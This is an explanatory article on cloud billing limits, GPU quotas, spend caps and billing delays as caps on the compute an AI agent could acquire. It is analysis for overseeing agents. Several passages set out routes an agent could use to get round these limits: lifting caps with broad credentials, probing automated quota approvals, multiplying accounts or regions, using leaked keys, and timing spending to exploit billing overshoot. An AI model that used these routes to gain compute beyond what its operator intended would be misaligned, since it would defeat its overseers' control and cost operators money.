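# Cloud billing limits, prepaid credits and quotas as caps on the compute an AI agent can acquire

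## How cloud providers limit what a customer can use and spend

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure own the machines and charge customers by the hour, the second or the request. The most important machines for artificial intelligence have GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform the large calculations needed to train and run models. This capacity is usually called compute, and it can be measured in machine-hours or in dollars of rental.

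An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, including a cloud account. An agent that needs more compute than it started with will usually have to rent it. Cloud providers limit how much each customer can use and owe, mostly to prevent unpaid debts, overloaded data centres and surprise bills. Together, these limits may also cap how much compute an agent can acquire.

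### Renting a machine

To open an account, a new AWS customer provides an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. Activation usually takes minutes but can take a day. The customer then has a password for logging in and keys, which are long secret strings for programs to use. Keys make a cloud account usable by an AI agent, because a program that holds one can start machines without human involvement, within the permissions the owner attached to that key.

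AWS compares its pricing to that of water and electricity. It measures usage, issues an invoice at the end of the month and by default charges the card on file. Such an account is postpaid. A customer who starts a machine on the first of the month uses it for weeks before paying, so the provider is in effect lending. The AWS Customer Agreement lets AWS bill more often than monthly if it suspects fraud or thinks the customer might not pay.

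With a prepaid account, the customer pays before using the service rather than after. OpenAI, which sells metered access to its models through an API (an interface to which programs send requests), puts new API customers on prepaid accounts. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the customer buys at least $5 of credit and usage draws it down. The provider still lends a very small amount, because access may continue for a while after the credit runs out, and OpenAI deducts the shortfall from the next purchase.

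The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, is normally responsible for paying the bill. AWS's customer agreement makes the account holder responsible for all activity under the account, authorised or not, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. The agreement also lets customers disclose private keys to "agents and subcontractors" working for them. In a contract, "agents" ordinarily means people or firms, but an operator who gives a key to software owes the money whether or not the term covers software.

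### The kinds of limit

A quota is a provider's limit on how much of a resource an account may use at once or over a set period. Google Cloud has three kinds. Allocation quotas cap how many machines a customer holds at one time, rate quotas cap requests per minute or per day, and concurrent quotas cap how many long operations run at the same time. Its documentation gives the example of a quota of 100 virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that each behave like a whole one). A customer who has 99 and asks for ten more gets an error, though a request for one would succeed. Google Cloud refuses the request before the machines start, so the customer isn't charged for them.

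Quotas also often cover only part of what a customer uses. Google Cloud applies most of its quotas to a project, which is a subdivision of the customer's resources, and usage in one project doesn't count against another's quota. AWS sets most of its quotas per region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. A customer's total allowance is therefore often larger than the quota shown for one project or region, because others may have similar quotas. Google Cloud separately limits how many projects a user can create.

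A spend cap is a dollar amount at which the provider stops or pauses usage. AWS lets customers set a monthly maximum for a project and pauses the project when usage reaches it, though only some customers had access to this feature as of August 2026. The Google Cloud cap described in *Manage spend cap budgets* covers only one service within one project. Four services qualify, all of them API-based, and ordinary virtual machines are not included. Google Cloud warns that enforcement lags behind usage, so spending can exceed the cap, and the customer pays for this overshoot.

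A budget alert looks similar to a spend cap on a settings page, but it only notifies the customer that spending has passed a threshold and by itself stops nothing. The names can mislead. In *Create cloud budgets*, a guide from the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, a sample configuration sets a field named "limit_amount" to 1200, but this only triggers an email when forecast monthly spending passes $1,200. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* uses the more accurate term "alerts-only" budgets, although an owner can write software that reacts to the alerts. When Google Cloud announced its spend caps, it acknowledged that traditional cost tools typically alert managers without enforcing a limit, and that many companies had built their own cut-offs, for instance by detaching the means of payment.

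Prepaid credit caps an account's total spending until someone adds more. OpenAI turns on automatic refilling by default when a customer sets up billing, and it charges the customer's card whenever the balance drops below a threshold. The customer can set a monthly limit on these refills but doesn't have to. Without one, spending is capped by what the card issuer will approve or by OpenAI's other limits, whichever is reached first.

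Usage tiers are levels of allowed usage that rise with an account's payments and age. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, the company automatically moves customers to higher tiers as their spending grows, which usually raises the rate at which they can send requests. The tier also determines the maximum prepaid balance an account can hold. These limits are unusual in that heavy, paid use loosens them. OpenAI separately sets a maximum monthly usage for each customer organisation, and its API returns different error codes depending on whether a customer has reached that maximum, reached a cap it set itself or run out of credit.

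Checks on new accounts come before any of these limits. Besides verifying a phone number with a code, AWS places a temporary $1 charge on a new card to verify that it works and hasn't been reported lost or stolen. Its agreement generally allows one account per email address. These checks confirm that a phone and a card exist, but establish little about who is using them. AWS enrols new customers in a Free plan that ends after six months or when the free credits run out, whichever comes first, but they can upgrade to a paid plan at any time.

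In a fraud hold, a provider suspends an account it distrusts. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the usage could be fraudulent or poses a security risk, and it can do the same over unpaid bills. AWS's customer agreement sets no dollar threshold for suspension, so neither an agent nor its operator can predict how much usage would trigger one.

Finally, a customer with enough quota may still find that no machines are available. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* advises customers who get this error to wait a few minutes, request fewer machines, or try another machine type or another zone (a separate location within a region). AWS explains elsewhere that the error is unrelated to the account's own limits. Availability changes with the time of day. Reserving machines ahead of time requires both enough quota and available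 machines.

| Limit | Who sets it | What it bounds | Who can raise or lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Provider | A rate: machines at once, or requests per minute or day | Provider, on request; AWS keeps some fixed |
| Spend cap | Account owner | A total: dollars per month | Account owner, or anyone with the right billing permission |
| Budget alert | Account owner | Nothing | Account owner |
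| Prepaid balance | Account owner picks the amount, provider sets the maximum, card issuer approves the payment | A total, until the next top-up | Anyone who can buy credit; automatic reload needs no person |
| Usage tier | Provider | At OpenAI, a rate of requests and the size of the prepaid balance | Provider, automatically as the account spends |
| New-account check | Provider, relying on the card issuer | The number of accounts, not the usage of any one | Nobody raises it; an applicant passes or fails |
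| Fraud hold | Provider | All usage, once it begins | Provider |
| Physical shortage | Nobody; it follows from stock and other customers' demand | A rate: machines available in one place at one time | Provider, by adding machines; other customers, by releasing theirs |

A quota limits how fast an account can spend, while a spend cap limits the total. Suppose a quota allows eight machines at $10 an hour each. The account can spend at most $80 an hour, or $57,600 in a 30-day month. If the owner sets a spend cap of $2,000 a month, the account reaches it after 25 hours. If a shortage leaves only two machines available, spending falls to $20 an hour and the account reaches the cap after 100 hours, having bought the same 200 machine-hours.

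If the quota is *q* machines, the price *p* dollars per machine-hour, the period *T* hours and the cap *C* dollars, spending on one account cannot exceed the smaller of *q* × *p* × *T* and *C*, ignoring overshoot. The smaller amount is the binding limit. Without a cap, the limit is *q* × *p* × *T*, which grows for as long as somebody keeps paying.

### Limits the agent cannot change, and limits the operator cannot change

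A limit is external to the agent if the agent cannot change it with the permissions it has, and external to the operator if the operator cannot change it either. A spend cap set by the account owner is external only to the agent. At AWS, the project owner can remove a spend limit at any time, and if a project has stopped because it reached its limit, AWS reactivates it once the owner raises the limit.

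A spend cap protects an operator from an agent that overspends by mistake or against instructions. It offers no protection when the operator wants the agent to have more compute, or when the agent persuades the operator that it needs more. The agent may also be able to lift the cap itself. Google Cloud ties the power to configure and lift caps to particular permissions, and an agent has those permissions if the operator gives it full owner's credentials, perhaps because that was quicker than working out a narrower set.

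The provider decides quotas, usage tiers and fraud holds, so neither the customer nor the agent controls them. These limits are less effective if the provider readily relaxes them on request, and at Google Cloud automated systems evaluate most requests for a higher quota. The AWS customer agreement also forbids using the service in a way intended to get around quotas, but this is a promise by the customer and mainly constrains customers who have something to lose from a suspension.

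### Four ways an agent can stand to an account

Which limits apply, and who has an interest in keeping them low, depends on whose account it is and whose money.

1. The agent uses its operator's credentials. This is the ordinary case, for example a coding agent with a cloud key in its working environment. The agent gets whatever quotas and tier the operator has built up, possibly over years, and the bill goes to the operator.

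2. The agent uses someone else's credentials without permission, such as a leaked key. The victim's limits now apply, and a long-standing customer's limits may be generous. The victim has every reason to keep a cap in place, if there is one, and the provider has reason to impose a fraud hold.

3. The agent opens a new account, or somebody opens one for it. Here the new-account checks apply, along with the low starting allowances.

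4. The agent pays from funds it holds, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls. The provider need not lend anything, and no operator's card stands behind the purchase. What the agent can buy depends on the balance and on whatever it manages to earn or obtain from others.

Opening an account used to require a person at several steps, but Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced in April that agents could open one on a user's behalf. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and supplies a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. The user must still accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe, rather than the cloud provider or the account owner, also sets a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend with any one provider.

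The default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately. Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, counts 49 providers in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. An agent could therefore spend $4,900 a month if it used the full default at every one, although many of them sell things other than compute. Banna also says that users can now set their own cap for each provider, so the limit constrains the agent but not its operator, who can raise or lower it.

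### What providers built the limits for

AWS and Google Cloud have published their reasons for setting quotas. AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) said quotas keep the service available to all customers and protect customers from spending they did not intend. AWS's *Manage service quotas and constraints* adds that quotas protect services from abuse, meaning floods of requests. AWS says quotas on new accounts let activity grow gradually and make a huge bill from a sudden spike less likely. Google Cloud says its quotas promote fairness between customers and reduce spikes in demand.

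Most of this reasoning assumes a customer who wants to avoid overspending and will ask for more compute when they need it. That assumption doesn't fit an agent that seeks compute for its own ends, or an operator who wants the agent to have as much as possible. Limits can still restrict these customers, though nobody designed them for that purpose. For example, a quota of zero GPU machines stops an agent just as it stops a careless student, as long as the quota stays at zero.

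Account limits cap the compute an agent can acquire only if one of them bounds the total and neither the agent nor a willing operator can lift it. The number of accounts must also be limited. If each account allows at most *B* dollars of compute and the agent can use *n* accounts, it can acquire up to *n* × *B* dollars of compute. For accounts the agent opens itself, the main constraint on *n* is the need for a phone verification code and a working payment card.

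## GPU quotas on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and how increases are approved

A new AWS account can normally start a small ordinary machine within minutes, but it can't start a GPU machine. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for both P machines, which carry Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and G machines, which carry smaller ones. EC2 is AWS's machine-rental service, and customers rent on-demand machines by the second without a commitment. AWS adds that a new or little-used account may get less than the default.

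Even for GPU machines, AWS measures these quotas in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of a computer's ordinary processor. Each account has a separate quota in each region for each machine family or group of similar families. Stopped machines don't count towards the quota, but capacity that a customer holds under an on-demand reservation counts even when idle.

AWS has quotas partly to guard against accidental spending. This is a serious risk with GPUs, because one large GPU machine left running by mistake costs over $1,300 a day.

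### What a quota of 192 vCPUs allows

AWS's p5.48xlarge machine has 192 vCPUs and eight Nvidia H100s, GPUs widely used for AI. A P quota of 192 vCPUs in one region therefore allows one such machine. Two price trackers, Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* and DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, list its on-demand price in Northern Virginia as $55.04 an hour in 2026. Running it for a 720-hour month costs $39,628.80 and provides 5,760 GPU-hours.

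More generally, if the quota is *Q* vCPUs and each machine uses *v*, the customer can run *Q*/*v* machines, rounded down. This number is the *q* in the earlier formula *q* × *p* × *T*, so spending still grows with the number of hours *T*. Running the same machine for a year costs about $482,000 and requires no second approval.

A vCPU quota doesn't fix the number of GPUs either. AWS also rents a smaller machine, p5.4xlarge, with one H100 and 16 vCPUs. A quota of 192 vCPUs allows twelve of these, which gives twelve H100s instead of eight. At DoiT's price of $6.88 an hour each, they cost $59,443 a month, 50% more than the single large machine.

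Customers can also change machines within a family without requesting another quota increase. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the example of swapping two older P4 machines for one machine with eight B200s, a much newer GPU. Both options use 192 vCPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists prices for machines reserved in advance. In August 2026, the older pair cost $23.60 an hour and the newer machine cost $98.84. An agent could therefore quadruple its hourly spending without exceeding its approved quota.

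Quotas apply separately in each region, so a customer can get more machines by using several regions. AWS has 34 ordinary regions, by a count of the list in *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas*, though not all of them offer H100s. Its reservation price list covers p5.48xlarge in 11 regions. An account with a quota of 192 in each of those 11 could run 11 machines at once, for about $436,000 a month at the Virginia price. The actual bill would differ because prices vary by region. DoiT, for example, lists the same machine at $68.80 an hour in Northern California. The customer must also request each region's increase separately.

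AWS also rents out spare machines, called Spot machines, at a discount, but it can take them back. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes a vCPU limit for them in each account and region, separate from the on-demand limit. The lowest Spot price DoiT listed for p5.48xlarge in Northern Virginia was $16.53 an hour, so a fixed budget would buy over three times as many machine-hours as at the on-demand price. Spot machines suit an agent whose work can survive interruptions.

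### Requesting an increase

To raise a quota on the AWS website, a customer chooses a service and one of its quotas, then enters a new value. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, a program can make the same request with one command that contains the service code, the quota code and the desired value. AWS records the account number and the identity that made the request, such as a particular user. The new value must be higher than the current one, so an operator can't use this form to lower a quota to restrain an agent.

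AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, who can approve, partly approve or refuse them. It doesn't publish the threshold between the two. An increase may take a couple of days to take effect. For GPU machines, AWS advises customers to describe their use case, name the machine types they want and explain whether they will run them in parallel or one at a time. An approved increase is free, and AWS explains in *How do I increase my service quotas* that customers pay only for what they use.

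A program can also request an increase without involving support staff. AWS (2019) documents a setting, for its service in China, that prevents a request from opening a support case. If AWS can't grant the increase automatically, it marks the request "Not approved". An agent could in principle submit requests of different sizes this way and learn how much AWS's software will grant, without a person reading any of them. AWS may have undocumented safeguards against repeated attempts.

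Since November 2025, AWS customers have been able to opt in to a feature that adjusts quotas in line with usage (AWS, 2025). According to *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, the feature files a request for an increase when usage passes 80% of a quota and can file another when it passes 95%. Software processes these requests without a support case and gives no detailed reason for a refusal. *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* mentions "predefined criteria" but doesn't list them. After a refusal, a customer can file a manual request, which may succeed because support engineers can consider more context.

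EC2 also raises on-demand quotas without a request as an account uses more. The rules for this are unpublished too, according to one member's reply on AWS's community forum under the title *description of automatic increase of spot instance quotas*. AWS's own guide to on-demand machines is consistent with that reading, since it mentions the increases without giving a formula.

Account history affects approval, although AWS reveals little about how it weighs that history. For smaller quotas, AWS tells new customers to use at least 90% of what they have before asking for more, and suggests building up activity with its free allowances. A customer with a GPU quota of zero has no GPU usage, so they can't follow the 90% guideline or receive usage-based increases. The first GPU quota therefore probably requires an explicit request, while later increases may not.

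In its reliability guide *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, AWS accepts that customers may automate quota requests for critical work but tells them to test for a "growth feedback loop", in which higher usage leads to a higher quota, which permits still higher usage. If each step raised a quota by half, six steps would multiply it by more than eleven. An agent that starts more machines whenever it has room could set off this loop without requesting a larger quota itself.

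### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud counts GPUs directly. A project has a quota for each GPU model in each region, plus a global quota on its GPUs across all regions. A customer who wants eight H100s needs both quotas to be at least eight. The global quota typically starts at zero, and it prevents customers from combining regional quotas to get more GPUs, which AWS allows. If the global quota is eight, a project with quotas of eight GPUs in each of 11 regions can still use only eight GPUs in total. Despite its name, the global quota covers only one project.

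Microsoft Azure, like AWS, measures its quotas in vCPUs. It applies them to each subscription, its unit for grouping and billing resources. In each region, a subscription has one quota for each family of machines and another for all machines together. The quota for a GPU family often starts at zero in a new subscription. Because both kinds of quota are regional, a subscription's allowances in different regions can add up.

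All three companies automate many decisions on quota increases. Google Cloud says the factors it considers include the length of a customer's history and the availability of resources, but it doesn't publish how it weighs them. Azure usually decides requests made on its website within minutes, and customers can take requests that fail there to support staff. Microsoft's documentation for its machine-learning service describes a quota as a credit limit rather than a guarantee of capacity. That description fits all three providers because a higher quota lets a postpaid customer run up a larger debt before the first invoice arrives.

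### Several accounts in one organisation

AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation with a single bill, but on-demand quotas still apply to each account separately. Ten accounts, each with a P quota of 192 in each of 11 regions, could together run 110 of the large H100 machines, at a cost of about $4.4 million a month. This would take 110 approvals, because each account needs an increase in each region.

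AWS restricts this kind of growth by limiting the number of accounts in an organisation, although customers can ask for more, and by giving each new account its own low quotas. It may also verify new accounts individually. In *Account Verification issue with new accounts joined under existing AWS Organization*, a post on AWS's forum, a customer complained that verification had stopped new accounts from using services even though they belonged to an established organisation. It is unclear from this one complaint how often that happens.

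AWS does set an organisation-wide limit on its scarcest machines. Customers can reserve GPU machines for fixed dates by paying in advance for Capacity Blocks, which don't count towards the on-demand quota. *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, explains that reservations of P5 machines have one quota per account and another for the whole organisation. Opening more accounts inside the organisation can't get around the second quota. But several accounts can now use a block that the customer buys once, according to AWS's February announcement, *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026).

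An organisation-wide limit covers only the accounts that AWS knows are connected. If an agent opened unrelated accounts, or used keys belonging to unrelated victims, each account's limits would apply separately.

### Quotas on hosted models

An agent can sometimes use more GPUs without renting them. Amazon Bedrock, for example, runs models from Anthropic and other developers on machines that AWS manages, and charges customers for what they send and receive. A customer with a GPU quota of zero may still be able to use Bedrock.

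Bedrock sets quotas on requests per minute and tokens per minute for each model in each account and region. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Some models also have daily token quotas. An account with a quota of one million tokens per minute for one model, and no tighter daily limit, could use up to 43.2 billion tokens in a 30-day month. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $216,000. Companies that sell access to their own models, such as OpenAI, combine similar rate limits with usage tiers.

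### An approved quota does not reserve a machine

A quota lets a customer start a machine only if one is free, and in 2026 there often wasn't one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that AWS had sold its large allocations of capacity for 2026, most of those for 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026).

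AWS reserves some capacity for Bedrock and for on-demand customers. But InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that practitioners had trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand and described similar problems at other providers. In a question listed under AWS re:Post's *All Content tagged with Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer reported capacity errors when trying to start a single, fairly modest GPU machine in Frankfurt.

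The shortage probably restricts large acquisitions more than small ones. An agent that wants a thousand machines for a month is competing with companies that signed contracts years ahead. If it wants only one, it can draw on the capacity AWS holds back. When none is available, it can retry automatically every few minutes, day and night, in every region where it has a quota, at almost no cost.

Scarcity also raises prices, which reduces what a fixed budget can buy. AWS raised its Capacity Block prices three times in 2026. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported a rise of about 15% in January, which took a machine with eight H200s, the successor to the H100, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. A rise of about 20% in July took it to $47.76. *Amazon-Aktie*, from the German finance site finanzen.net, then reported a further increase of about 15%, which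 would bring the machine to roughly $55. On-demand prices were more stable. The July increase did not affect any other EC2 prices, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026).

Smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs often charge less than AWS. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices. One such company, Nebius, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A $2,000 budget buys about 290 H100-hours at DoiT's AWS price of $6.88 and about 730 at $2.74. An agent with a dollar limit therefore has a reason to rent from other providers, where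 AWS's quotas don't apply.

The shortage also affected these companies. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, established suppliers were demanding multi-year contracts with larger down payments, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of H100s on one-year contracts had risen 60% in a year. Down payments are a serious obstacle for an agent with little money of its own.

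But a shortage can end quickly. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of computing power and falling rental prices. This seems to conflict with Jassy's account of AWS, though both could be true if the surplus was mostly at other companies. Using scarcity to limit agents means depending on other customers' demand, which nobody controls.

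### Whether approval is a human checkpoint

When a customer requests a GPU quota increase, an employee of the provider may read what the customer plans to do with the GPUs, so the approval process could act as a human check on an agent seeking more compute. AWS states on its page about automatic quota management that manual requests go through support staff "with human review", but it states in its instructions for making a request that it usually approves smaller ones automatically. A person therefore probably reviews large requests but may never see small ones.

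The reviewer of a large request sees the account number, the identity that made the request, the quota, the value and any explanation the customer wrote. Support staff can presumably also look up the account's payments and past usage, since AWS says they consider "account-specific factors". None of this reliably distinguishes a person from an AI agent. The identity's name might suggest software, but ordinary scripts also file quota requests, and AWS provides tools for this. An agent that can write a competent business email can also write a plausible use case. The published steps don't include asking whether an AI agent made the request or will control the machines.

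Human review may still stop an agent for other reasons. A reviewer has reason to be suspicious of a request for a hundred H100 machines from a week-old account with no payment history, whether a person or an agent sent it. The check is much weaker for an agent that works inside an established company's account. That account may already have a large enough quota for the agent to start the machines without asking AWS. If the agent does have to ask, the company's good record makes approval more likely.

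The operator is better placed to impose a checkpoint. On AWS, a program can file a quota request only if its credentials allow it, and the operator can withhold that permission. The agent would then have to ask a person at the company, who knows the agent's task and can ask why it needs more. This works only if the operator also keeps automatic adjustment off and the existing quota is small, because the agent can use the existing quota without new permission.

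## Spend caps that stop resources: AWS and Google Cloud in 2026

An operator who wants to limit an agent's total spending needs a spend cap, because a quota limits only the rate of spending. Until 2026, AWS and Google Cloud mostly offered budget alerts instead, partly because providers learn what a customer has spent only after a delay. Each service measures its own usage, and a billing system then collects the measurements and applies prices, discounts and credits. Nambi (2026) acknowledged in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that this can take hours, so a cap that relied on these figures could act hours late.

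Stopping a customer's resources can also do more damage than the bill. A shop whose website goes down loses sales. Some charges also continue when no machine is running, because stored data takes up disk space, so a provider would have to delete the data to stop every charge.

Cut-offs that customers built themselves had mixed results. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes the usual one on Google Cloud, in which a budget alert triggered a small program that detached the billing account from the project. The alert could arrive hours after a spike, and detaching the account shut down everything in the project, including databases and storage. Budget Controls for AWS, an add-on that AWS released in September 2024, sends an email when spending reaches 80% of a budget and takes automated action at 90%. The first version acted only on EC2 machines, and some storage and networking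 charges continue regardless.

Microsoft Azure already had a spending limit for free accounts and other subscriptions that include credits. The limit is on by default and equals the credit. When the customer uses up the credit, Azure disables the services they deployed. The customer can remove the limit and pay for further use, but can't change its amount. Azure doesn't offer the limit on ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions, so it protects students and people trying out the service but not the postpaid accounts that can run up large debts. The Free plan that AWS (2025) introduced for new customers is similar, with up to $200 in credits.

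### AWS spend limits

AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September 2026 (Willison, *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, 2026). They are part of a new sign-up process that AWS was introducing gradually and only for new customers (Help Net Security, *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions*, 2026). As of mid-October, AWS was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers (Heaton, *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, 2026). Most established AWS accounts, which tend to have the largest quotas, therefore probably couldn't use it that autumn.

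The owner sets a monthly limit for each project, which here means one AWS account plus its sharing settings. The lowest limit AWS accepts is $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS bases the estimate on spending so far that month and the resources running. If spending in the previous month was high, that amount becomes the minimum.

Reaching a limit is disruptive, so AWS sets this minimum to keep ordinary variations in usage from triggering one. But the minimum makes it harder to restrain an agent that is already overspending. If an agent spent $800 last month, the owner may be unable to set a limit of $100 this month. If the estimate is high because many machines are running, the owner has to stop some of them before AWS will accept a lower limit.

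AWS notifies people when spending reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, or when the project is on track to reach it within ten days. The owner can also turn on three controls that act before the limit:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new resources from starting. Those already running continue.
- About five days before, AWS pauses idle resources. It counts a GPU machine as idle only if, among other conditions, the GPU did no work for more than 99% of the past 14 days.
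- About four days before, AWS pauses the active resources that cost the most. For an EC2 machine this means shutting it down permanently after saving copies of its disks.

A project with a $3,000 limit that spends a steady $100 a day would reach the limit on day 30. AWS would block new machines around day 23 and shut down the most expensive running machines around day 26. The idle rule would have little effect on an agent that keeps its GPUs busy.

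The controls are less useful against a sudden increase in spending. One machine with eight H100s, at $55.04 an hour, would use up the $3,000 in about 54 hours, so the project would be less than seven days from its limit as soon as the machine started. AWS could still block a second machine or shut down the first, but only after its forecast reflected the new spending.

When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and keeps its data, but permanently deletes the data if the owner takes no action within 90 days. AWS's descriptions differ slightly on how long the pause lasts. The announcement that Willison quotes says AWS pauses the project "for that month", while the documentation tells owners to reactivate it by raising the limit and doesn't mention an automatic restart.

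AWS also doesn't make clear who pays for any overshoot. It says that pausing the project keeps costs within the limit. But to reactivate a paused project, the owner must set a limit that covers spending to date plus "any usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS absorbs or postpones some charges once a project reaches its limit, though it doesn't explain which ones.

A customer can set spend limits on at most ten projects and can leave other projects without one. Ten projects with monthly limits of $1,000 each could together spend $10,000 a month. Spending on any further project would be limited only by its quotas and by how much credit AWS was willing to extend.

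### Google Cloud spend caps

In March 2026 Google let developers set a monthly cap on each project's spending on the Gemini API, the interface to its Gemini models. The cap takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess (Mynavi News, *Google、Gemini APIにプロジェクト単位の支出上限機能 「予算超過リスク」抑制へ*, 2026). A broader version, built into Google Cloud's budgets, became available in preview on 27 July (Google Cloud, *Cloud Billing release notes*) and generally available in November (InfoQ, *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets*, 2026).

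The caps cover four services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI, for building and running AI models), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The last two let customers run code without managing machines. Aleinikov counts six because he includes two products from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. But according to Firebase, its caps act on the same four underlying services.

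Each cap covers one service in one project, so an operator who caps each of the four services at $500 a month allows that project to spend up to $2,000 a month in total. Google Cloud doesn't offer a single cap for several projects or for a whole organisation.

When estimated spending passes the cap, Google Cloud blocks new requests to the capped service, while requests in progress finish and incur charges. The estimate uses list prices and ignores discounts and credits, so customers with large discounts hit the cap before their actual bills reach it. Google Cloud keeps the customer's data and continues to charge for fixed resources such as storage. AWS instead stops the whole project and eventually deletes the data.

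*Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (武井, 2026) reports a July test of the preview by an engineer at G-gen, a Japanese company that resells Google Cloud. He set caps of ¥100, less than a dollar, on Cloud Run and on the Agent Platform. Google Cloud stopped Cloud Run after spending had gone slightly over the cap. On the Agent Platform, a script requested one image after another until the fortieth request returned an error. Spending rose so quickly there that he never received the warnings due at 50% and 80% of the cap, only the email at 100%. An operator who relied on those warnings to catch a fast-spending agent would have had no notice before the stop.

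The test also worked on a reseller's account, although Google Cloud's documentation excludes such accounts. 武井 advises reseller customers not to rely on this, because Google Cloud could enforce the exclusion at any time. Many companies buy cloud services through resellers, so the exclusion could leave many of the accounts that agents use without a cap.

In the preview, a service that reached its cap stayed blocked until someone lifted the cap. Since general availability, Google Cloud has lifted caps automatically on the first day of each month. This helps businesses that want their service back, but it also gives an agent a new allowance every month without anyone approving it. An agent with a $1,000 cap could spend $1,000 on 31 August and another $1,000 on 1 September. Over a year it could spend $12,000, plus any overshoot.

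### Whether the caps cover GPU machines

Google Cloud's spend caps don't cover its virtual machines, including those with GPUs. Aleinikov confirms that the caps don't stop machines on Compute Engine, Google Cloud's service for renting them, or in GKE, its service for managing groups of them. Even if an operator capped all four eligible services at $100 each, an agent with a GPU quota could still rent H100s for tens of thousands of dollars a month.

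A cap does restrict some other ways of using GPUs. An agent that sends requests to Gemini uses GPUs or similar chips in Google's data centres, and the cap eventually blocks those requests. Customers can also run their own code on GPUs through Cloud Run and the Agent Platform. The cap's effect is less clear for a long training job already running when spending reaches the cap, because Google Cloud lets work in progress finish.

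AWS's spend limits appear to cover GPU machines. AWS says it stops all of a project's resources at the limit, and it has specific rules for deciding when machines in the P and G families are idle. But AWS doesn't offer every service through the new sign-up process, and a new account would normally still need a GPU quota above zero.

In late 2026, few customers had access to the spend cap that covered GPU machines. The generally available cap excluded these machines, so for most existing accounts a quota was still the more dependable limit on GPU rental.

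### Billing delay and overshoot

Overshoot depends on how fast an account spends and how long the provider takes to notice. If the spending rate is *r* dollars an hour and the billing delay is *d* hours, then:

overshoot = *r* × *d*

Suppose an account has a $1,000 cap and spends $50 an hour. It reaches the cap after 20 hours. If the cost data arrives 24 hours late, the account spends another $1,200 before the provider stops it, for a total of $2,200. If the delay is ten minutes, the account exceeds the cap by about $8.

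Nambi says that Google Cloud's caps on AI services trigger within minutes because they use quick estimates of cost. For services without such estimates, Google Cloud uses ordinary billing data, which usually arrives within a day but can take longer. AWS doesn't give a billing delay in its guide to spend limits, so customers can't calculate how far their spending could exceed a limit.

Firebase says its spend caps "are not 'hard caps'". In its example, a $10 cap takes effect at $11, and the customer pays the extra dollar. If the customer then raises the cap to $20, about $9 remains for the rest of the month.

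Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap somewhat below the most they can afford. Aleinikov suggests 80–90% of that amount. If the most the operator can afford is *L*, the cap should be no higher than *L* − *r* × *d*. In the ten-minute example, a cap of $990 would keep the total under $1,000. In the 24-hour example, no cap would do so, because the account would spend $1,200 during the delay alone.

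The rate also matters more than the average suggests. An agent could spend slowly until it was close to the cap and then start every machine its quota allowed. Quotas limit the damage here, because *r* can't exceed *q* × *p*, the number of machines multiplied by the hourly price. The most the account can spend in a month is then:

*C* + *q* × *p* × *d*

Here *C* is the cap. The 11 large H100 machines in the earlier case, one in each of 11 regions, cost about $605 an hour in total. After reaching the cap, they would add $101 to the bill with a ten-minute delay and about $14,500 with a 24-hour delay, whether the cap was $20 or $2,000. An agent that seeks as much compute as possible, regardless of the bill, could get far more from the overshoot than from the amount the operator meant to allow.

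### Checking the cost before use

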